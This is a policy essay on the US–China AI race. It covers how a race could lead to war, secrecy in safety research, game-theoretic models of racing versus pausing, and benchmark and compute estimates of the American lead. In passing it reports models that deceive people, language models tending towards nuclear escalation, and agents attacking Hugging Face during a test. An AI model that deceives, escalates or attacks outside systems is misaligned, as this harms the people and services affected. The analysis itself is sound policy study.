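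If the trouble is mainly between American companies, Washington could deal with much of it by imposing the same rules on all of them. Rivalry between countries would then matter chiefly as a reason not to impose those rules. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers a little evidence on how officials might behave. It reports on RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that being first would bring an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players in an exercise face no real consequences, so officials making real decisions might be more cautious. But the exercises suggest that people become impatient with checks when they believe that winning would be decisive.

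### How a race could lead to war

A government that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance might attack while it still can. The rival could promise not to abuse its power, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a promise would be credible.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Disbelief in superintelligence makes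 leaders less likely to start a war over AI, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states prevent a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any rival project that tries to build it, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow development for a while, but they worry that if the projects became too well defended to hack, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced model there.

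Mistakes of this sort are more likely with AI than with older weapons. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI, or even their own. Each side might therefore enter a crisis expecting to win. One of them might also have been hacked without knowing it.

Even if James Fearon is right that superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power, leaders might fear that it could, and so keep their weapons closer to launch and react to more ambiguous warnings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that swarms of autonomous drones could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatened force to stop them. The drones might also attack the command systems that a country needs to retaliate.

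Automation could also take the decision to fight away from people. Brundage describes a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. One side's automated defences react to a perceived threat, the other side's react to that, and serious fighting begins before anyone understands what is happening. A hotline between leaders would be too slow to help. This could happen without any commander wanting it, if each fears being slower than the enemy and so keeps removing the steps at which a person could object.

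The most frightening case is letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that people will keep control of that decision, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on this in 2024. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear state would keep people in control. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive. Rendall and colleagues accept that a machine might decide more rationally than a frightened person, but it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary could manipulate it. The strategist Kenneth Payne suggests that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

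Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite a 2024 experimental study by Rivera and colleagues, which found that language models had worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Those models are long out of date, so the study is weak evidence about current ones.

A slower race would give governments longer to prepare for these dangers but would not remove them, because armies would want faster weapons even if nobody were trying to build AGI. Brundage notes that the Cold War became fairly stable only after long work on deterrence theory, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

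### Keeping safety research secret

A laboratory that discovers why its models deceive people could help every other laboratory by publishing the explanation. In a race, it has reason to keep the explanation secret, because publishing might reveal how it trains its models. A government that regards AI as a weapon might also forbid its researchers to talk to foreigners. Rivals would then have to make the same discovery themselves, perhaps after an accident. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that knew how to align its AI would probably do so. If they are right, the secrecy hurts both sides.

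Secrecy also makes some problems harder to solve. Brundage cites secure chips, whose designs may need testing by many outside experts before anyone can trust them. If so, the United States and China can both have good security if they work on the chips openly, but will both stay vulnerable if they work in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that voters and legislators cannot debate risks that companies hide from them.

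Publishing research can conflict with the need to prevent theft, because a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easier for a thief or a careless rival to catch up. Laboratories could avoid much of this conflict by publishing safety methods while guarding the models themselves. But some discoveries make a model both safer and more useful, and a company would be reluctant to give those away.

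So far this is mostly a prediction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that anyone could download many frontier models. And when competition led Anthropic to weaken its pledge to pause, the company also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some redactions.

### Could faster development be safer?

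The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do and assume the worst. Her precedent is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If uncertainty causes the danger, it may be better to get through the period before AGI quickly.

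Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent wars once it exists. It could forecast how an enemy would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to a country's politics, and warn leaders before they made a mistake. Governments could agree on common ways of testing and reporting forecasts without sharing their systems, so that both sides in a crisis expected roughly the same consequences. She accepts that the systems will sometimes be wrong, and that errors could compound if officials treated the forecasts as neutral truth.

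She is right that a long slowdown that nobody could check might leave each side wondering for years whether the other was cheating. But in her account, speed helps only if governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got. She assumes they can, from published test results, the scale of training and similar signs. She admits that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secret could put itself at a disadvantage. This gives states a reason for secrecy, which grows stronger as competition intensifies.

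Kreps also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty to shorten. If it is only a few years away, as Brundage and Amodei expect, hurrying saves much less time and takes it from the years when people most need to test their systems and talk to their rivals. In any case, her recommendation is quite different from racing as its advocates usually describe it. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and warns against treating it as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first.

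## When does a state do better by pausing than by racing?

Whether a state gains by racing depends on what its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Game theorists study such situations by giving each player a number, called a payoff, for how much it values each possible result. They then look for stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. A stable outcome can still be bad. For example, two states may stay in a race that both dislike because either would be worse off if it stopped alone.

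People who see AI as a race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who disagree with this view, set it out in a table of payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). So both race and get 2, when both could have had 3. Promises to hold back don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its own.

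Now suppose that racing might cause an accident that hurts everyone, so that racing alone is worth only 2 and mutual racing only 1. A state now prefers to hold back if its rival does, because 3 is more than 2, but it still races if its rival races, because 1 is more than 0. In this situation, called a trust dilemma, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the fear that the other will race can be enough to keep both states racing, even though both would be better off holding back. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

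Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races, whereas in a trust dilemma it may be enough for each side to convince the other that it will hold back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the trust dilemma, which makes the trust dilemma the easier problem. Which dilemma the United States and China face depends on how valuable winning is, how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

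### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's caution and otherwise causes a disaster, so a caution of 0.5 means an even chance of disaster.

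A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value to a team of a rival's success depends on the enmity between them, ranging from 1 with no enmity to 0 with total enmity.

Suppose two bitter enemies know each other's abilities. The weaker side has nothing to lose, so it will drop every precaution if that might let it win. The stronger side can therefore be only as careful as its lead allows. If taking every precaution would slow it by twice its lead, it takes half of them, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With twice the lead, it could be completely safe. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it to improve safety. But halving the enmity would make the stronger side just as safe as doubling its lead, so the model also supports diplomacy.

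Its most surprising result is that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. In one example, two teams are bitter enemies, and their abilities can differ by up to twice the speed that either would gain by abandoning all precautions. The formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own ability, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if each knows both.

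A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability expects an even chance of winning, and a little extra haste would improve that chance too little to be worth the danger. When teams know only their own abilities, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team can win only against another weak team. When all abilities are public, any two closely matched teams take risks, even if both are strong, and this happens more often than two weak teams meet. But Armstrong and colleagues found that teams may be safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves if they are less hostile and taking risks matters much more than ability.

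More competitors generally make things worse. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', the risk of disaster rises from zero with two teams to 60 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2018: if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it.

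### What luck changes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a version with two states. The state with better performance is more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much more likely. The race is almost a lottery when decisiveness is very low, while the slightest edge wins when it is extremely high, as in the earlier model.

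They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, but those that learn they are close may cut corners. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness exceeds about 6. At that level, a state would win about 65 per cent of the time if its edge were a tenth of the performance it would give up to be completely safe.

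Sarah Kreps hopes that rivals will be calmer if they can see each other's progress, but the effect may depend on how much a small lead matters. If a few months' lead in AI decides everything, published test results showing that China is close behind the United States could make both countries less careful. If luck and slow deployment matter more, the same results would probably make them safer. So the people most convinced that a lead in AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage have the most reason to worry about openness between close rivals.

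Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to discourage the United States into giving up. But he never proved it, and the Americans, thinking they were behind, hurried to build their own. By 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 they had over 1,000. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, publicly showed a small Soviet lead, and the United States sped up its delayed programme and launched its own satellite four months later.

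These stories fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The boast and the launch also came in the same month, so it is hard to separate their effects. The United States might have built missiles just as fast if it had known the truth.

A long lead may also be less safe than Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high, so the United States might make itself less safe by pulling further ahead of a bitter enemy. However, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

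The analysis so far assumes that only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. If both sides contribute equally to the danger, bitter enemies who know nothing about their abilities may take only half as many precautions as in the first case, because a state's own care removes only part of the danger. This is probably closer to AI as it exists. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and other laboratories also run such tests.

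### Is the race to AGI a prisoner's dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, gives a condition for when a state does better by pausing than by racing. In its model, two equal countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk.

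A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of being first and B the value of being second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, the loss to each country from the extra risk, and a trust dilemma if it is less. For example, suppose a country that accelerates alone comes first 90 per cent of the time, and being first is worth 10 more than being second. The gain is then 4, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the extra risk lowers each country's payoff by less than 4.

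Despite the report's title, the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. But in Abraham and colleagues' analysis, a country can't benefit from holding back alone. Both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, so a country that holds back alone reduces its chance of winning without preventing any of the harm.

The choice of when to deploy AGI can work the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the first developer to deploy AGI wins almost the whole market if the system is aligned and causes a global catastrophe if it isn't. A developer with no rival could wait until a catastrophe was unlikely. But if a rival is about to deploy an equally risky system, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, so only the market affects the decision. A developer could reason this way correctly and still help cause a disaster that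 everyone wanted to avoid.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk of doom is already high enough to create a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather not build superintelligence as long as its rival doesn't either. If winning is worth 1, doom is worth −9 and a world in which nobody builds is worth 0, a country that builds alone with a 10 per cent risk of doom can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. At any higher risk, building alone is worse than nobody building. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

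One commenter replied that leaders may not weigh the outcomes this way. For an ageing president, superintelligence could mean living more or less forever, which would make winning worth a great deal to him personally. The post's author also concedes that if losing is not too bad and the risk is very low, both sides may prefer racing to a mutual pause.

Danger that builds up over time can change which choice is better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players each earn 2 in a round if both are unsafe, but only 1 if both are safe. Over a whole race, players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while players who are always unsafe can expect 68 before accounting for their chance of losing everything at the end. If that chance is above about 13 per cent, both would be better off safe. But being unsafe still earns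 more in every round, so a player who looks only one round ahead will see no reason to stop.

Real countries also decide repeatedly, so Abraham and colleagues model a repeated choice in which AGI arrives at an unpredictable time and ordinary AI earns both countries money until then. Each country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other does so once. The threat works best if both expect AGI to be a long way off and if they earn more from ordinary AI when both are careful than when both hurry. Companies that profit from quick releases may doubt that being careful earns more. If the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because there is less future cooperation to lose. A country must also be able to detect that its rival has accelerated, so verification matters here too.

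### When pausing pays

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues go further and argue that a state may gain by pausing even if its rival races. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. One of its seven authors is Leonard Dung, whose case against racing appears earlier, and two others work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence.

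They use four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. It runs from 0, when losing is just as good, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is meant to capture doubt about whether ASI is possible. In the equations, though, someone always builds it, and uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict.

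Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses stops for a while to make development as safe as possible, and can still win afterwards. Pausing is therefore more attractive than it would be if it meant giving up superintelligence for good. Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that paused never causes a catastrophe, while a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing one.

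They find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because catastrophe would be so damaging. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Opponents of unilateral restraint fear this last world. Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

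A simplified example shows how these worlds arise. It is an illustration that follows the equations in the paper's appendix, not an estimate of the real odds. Two states are exactly level, so each wins half the time if they make the same choice. If only one races, assume that it wins 90 per cent of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. With W = 1, so that losing is worth nothing, each state can expect these payoffs:

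| Own choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

A state that races alone, for instance, wins 90 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent of those wins are safe, so its chance of a safe win is 76.5 per cent. It also has a 13.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

A state does better by racing only if C is below about 2 when its rival pauses, or below about 22 when its rival races. The second threshold is much higher because pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 per cent, while cutting the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 10 per cent. When C is below 2, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2 and 22 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 22 each should pause whatever the other does. Subversion doesn't appear, because it requires one state to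 be ahead.

With the same numbers, if C is 3, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will pause too. If C is 10, a chance of about one in seven is enough. So a state that greatly fears losing control of AI could sensibly pause even if it is still quite suspicious of its rival.

Racing is less attractive when losing is less bad. With W = 0.5, the thresholds fall to about 0.5 and 10. The choice here depends only on the size of the gap between winning and losing relative to the gap between winning and catastrophe. A state does better by racing against a pausing rival if the first gap is more than about a third of the second, and against a racing rival if it is more than about 4 per cent. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore encourage restraint as much as new evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

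In the example, someone who thinks Chinese domination would be almost as bad as extinction sets W at 1 and C close to 0, and should favor racing. If they instead think extinction would be incomparably worse, they set C far above 22 and should favor pausing, even if no other state pauses.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control over AI as damaging. They cite more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 letter calling for a pause, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. This is good evidence of public worry but weaker evidence of what governments would do. A government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk without giving up anything, and it may still think losing to a rival would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

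### What the models leave out

The 15 per cent risk is the least well-supported number in the paper. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction were often around 5 per cent, while in an earlier survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. The model depends on how much more dangerous a racing developer would be than one that paused, which none of these figures measures.

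The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed risk. In the example with W = 1, if everything else stays the same, they rise to about 8 and 75 at a risk of 5 per cent and fall to about 0.5 and 8 at 30 per cent. They also depend on the assumption that a lone racer wins 90 per cent of the time. With the level of uncertainty in the paper's main chart, it would win about 82 per cent of the time, and the thresholds would be about 1.6 and 9. It is much safer to conclude that there is a range in which trust matters than to rely on any particular boundary.

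Roussel et al. and Abraham et al. both treat the United States and China as two unified players. But many firms are racing too, and a government that wants a pause may struggle to impose one on companies that profit from speed. A president facing an election in two years may care more about a boom before the vote than about a catastrophe that might come after it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation, but only a government that looks far enough ahead would act on them.

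Roussel and colleagues also assume that each state chooses only once and that the race ends when one of them builds ASI. A state that could change its mind might pause for a few months while the gains in safety were large, then resume when its rival came too close. It might also keep developing AI while spending more on safety, an option missing from the model. And if the losing state later built its own ASI, the winner's caution alone would not protect anyone.

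Differing beliefs may be the most serious omission. Suppose that W is 1 and both governments privately put C at 10, but each thinks the other puts it at 1. Each races because it expects its rival to, although neither wants a race. But if one government really does put C at 1, reassurance will not make it pause, and the other will race in response. An outside observer might not be able to tell the two situations apart for years.

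Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if a state's rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its rival does.

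## How far ahead of China is the United States?

In late 2026, most broad comparisons put the best Chinese models about six or seven months behind the best American ones, judged by public release dates. With a lead that short, the United States could not spend a year or two on safety and count on staying ahead. The estimate is uncertain, because the same Chinese model could be two months behind or eight, depending on who tested it and how. Some of the most widely quoted figures are percentages, which cannot be converted into months.

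### The lead in months

A lead stated in months is usually the time since American models were only as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates it from its Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no more than a point higher. Up to late 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The narrowest gap was four months. Every model at the frontier in this period was American.

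The American government's estimate is similar. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and committed to them before seeing the results. It then treated the models like students sitting an exam, assuming that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)) chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty δ. The chance is even when ability equals difficulty.

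On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a gap of 460 multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

The gap was smaller in cyber operations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Both are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. The comparison is between open and closed models, but nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

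The gap was wider on long tasks than on short ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and V4 Pro five. UK AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new, so V4 Pro was probably more than seven months behind at long attacks. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

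### Why a 2.7 per cent lead is misleading

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, a meaningless percentage that makes the American lead sound trivial. The figure reportedly compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464, which come from people who read two models' answers and vote for the better one. The rating scale has an arbitrary zero, so the 39-point gap can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 per cent, but neither would change any prediction about the votes.

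On such a scale, a 39-point lead means the stronger model can expect about 56 per cent of the votes (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))). The preference is real but slight, and it concerns only answers to the questions people happen to ask. When both models can answer a question well, voters may choose the one whose style they like. Their votes are weak evidence of which model could break into a network or do a week's programming unaided.

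Other reports give different percentages. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence as putting the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at "around 3 percent".

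The percentage of questions a model answers correctly has a real zero, but the gap between two models' percentages shrinks when the test is too easy for the best models. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent in a mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An average that includes many easy tests will make the two models look close.

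### Why estimates of the same model differ

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science benchmark, so there is no sign that DeepSeek invented its results.

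Private tests are especially useful because developers can't train their models on the questions. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI judged its overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2.

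Independent rankings also disagree. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated that V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 only 3.4 on a popular index published by the company Artificial Analysis. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, objects that short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58 per cent of that index. He thinks it measures everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's index for measuring general ability. If he is right, Chinese models are close behind at ordinary commercial work and further behind at the hardest problems. A company choosing a supplier would care mostly about the gap in commercial work, while a government worried about a decisive strategic advantage would care more about the gap on the hardest problems.

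People who agree on the scores can still measure the gap in months differently. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and no American model clearly beat it until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 reached 149.9 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release but less than five months after American models moved past that level, which is the point Epoch counts from. Epoch's method partly explains why it found open models only four months behind closed ones, on average, in early 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

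Release dates are also an imperfect guide to the lead, because a laboratory can use a model long before the public sees it. Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead on the grounds that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Some increase is plausible, but the two-month figure is one analyst's judgement. The correction should also change over time. For example, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the lead that outsiders could measure shrank, although OpenAI kept the ability it had built.

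### After Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model at the time. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the commanding American lead was gone. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building website interfaces. In a broader comparison of text answers, it also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 per cent less than that model.

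In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 pointed out that the list included no tests of cyber operations, biology, chemistry or long documents, and no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. He tentatively estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' index. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it at least four months behind, and his best guess was six.

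*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models in cyber operations, but it doesn't estimate the gap in months. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting a flaw in browser software, Kimi K3 never became able to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so in 20. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably attack a small, poorly defended company by itself if someone gave it initial access.

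The estimates for the three Chinese models differ by a factor of two or more:

| Chinese model | Months behind on Artificial Analysis' index | Months behind on other measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 (yaroslavvb) | About 8 overall (CAISI); 5 on short cyber tasks (UK AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 (yaroslavvb) | About 6 overall (CAISI); 4 to 7 in cyber operations (UK AISI) |
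| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1.2 to 1.6 (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 on Epoch's index (scaling01) |

For some purposes the gap hardly matters. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A test that most models pass can't show which is the most capable, but plenty of paying customers have tasks that most models can do.

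All these figures are backward-looking. A government deciding how long it could pause needs to know how long China would take to reach the level of today's American models. That can be much longer than the past figures suggest, particularly just after an American laboratory has made a large advance. If Chinese models keep improving at their recent rate, scaling01 expects them to match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forecast is uncertain, partly because he had to estimate Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index. It also assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same rate without new American models to learn from.

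By late November, the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Part of the change came from tests that Artificial Analysis had added to the index. Chinese models do worse on these tests, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. Epoch's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 still put the gap at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine months if Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

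### The lead in compute

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in models. Parrack estimates that it has about 9 times as much compute as China. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, counting the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

These ratios measure different things. A country's total includes chips that aren't used for frontier models, such as those running ordinary cloud services. The ratio between laboratories would be higher if the leading American developers controlled a larger share of their country's chips than the leading Chinese ones do. This is plausible because China's chips are spread across technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as well as start-ups such as DeepSeek. People easily confuse the two ratios. For example,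 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the countries.

Parrack also estimates that one leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The ratio between groups of laboratories could still be higher if the American group has more members or if the Chinese company he chose is unusually well equipped. But 3.5 and 16 are far enough apart that the estimates may differ in their chip counts as well as their definitions, and smuggled chips are particularly hard to count.

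Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute would make research about 1.9 times as fast if the models were equally good, so the speedup is roughly the square root of the compute advantage. IFP calculates that a 16-fold compute advantage should give American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

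Compute also determines how much a country can use the AI it has built. If Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, in offices, factories or the armed forces. For people who doubt, as Fearon does, that a slightly better model would bring military dominance, this ratio is probably more important than the gap in months.

### How estimates have shaped policy

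In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. The company said R1 had cost just $6 million to train. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, the largest such loss in American history.

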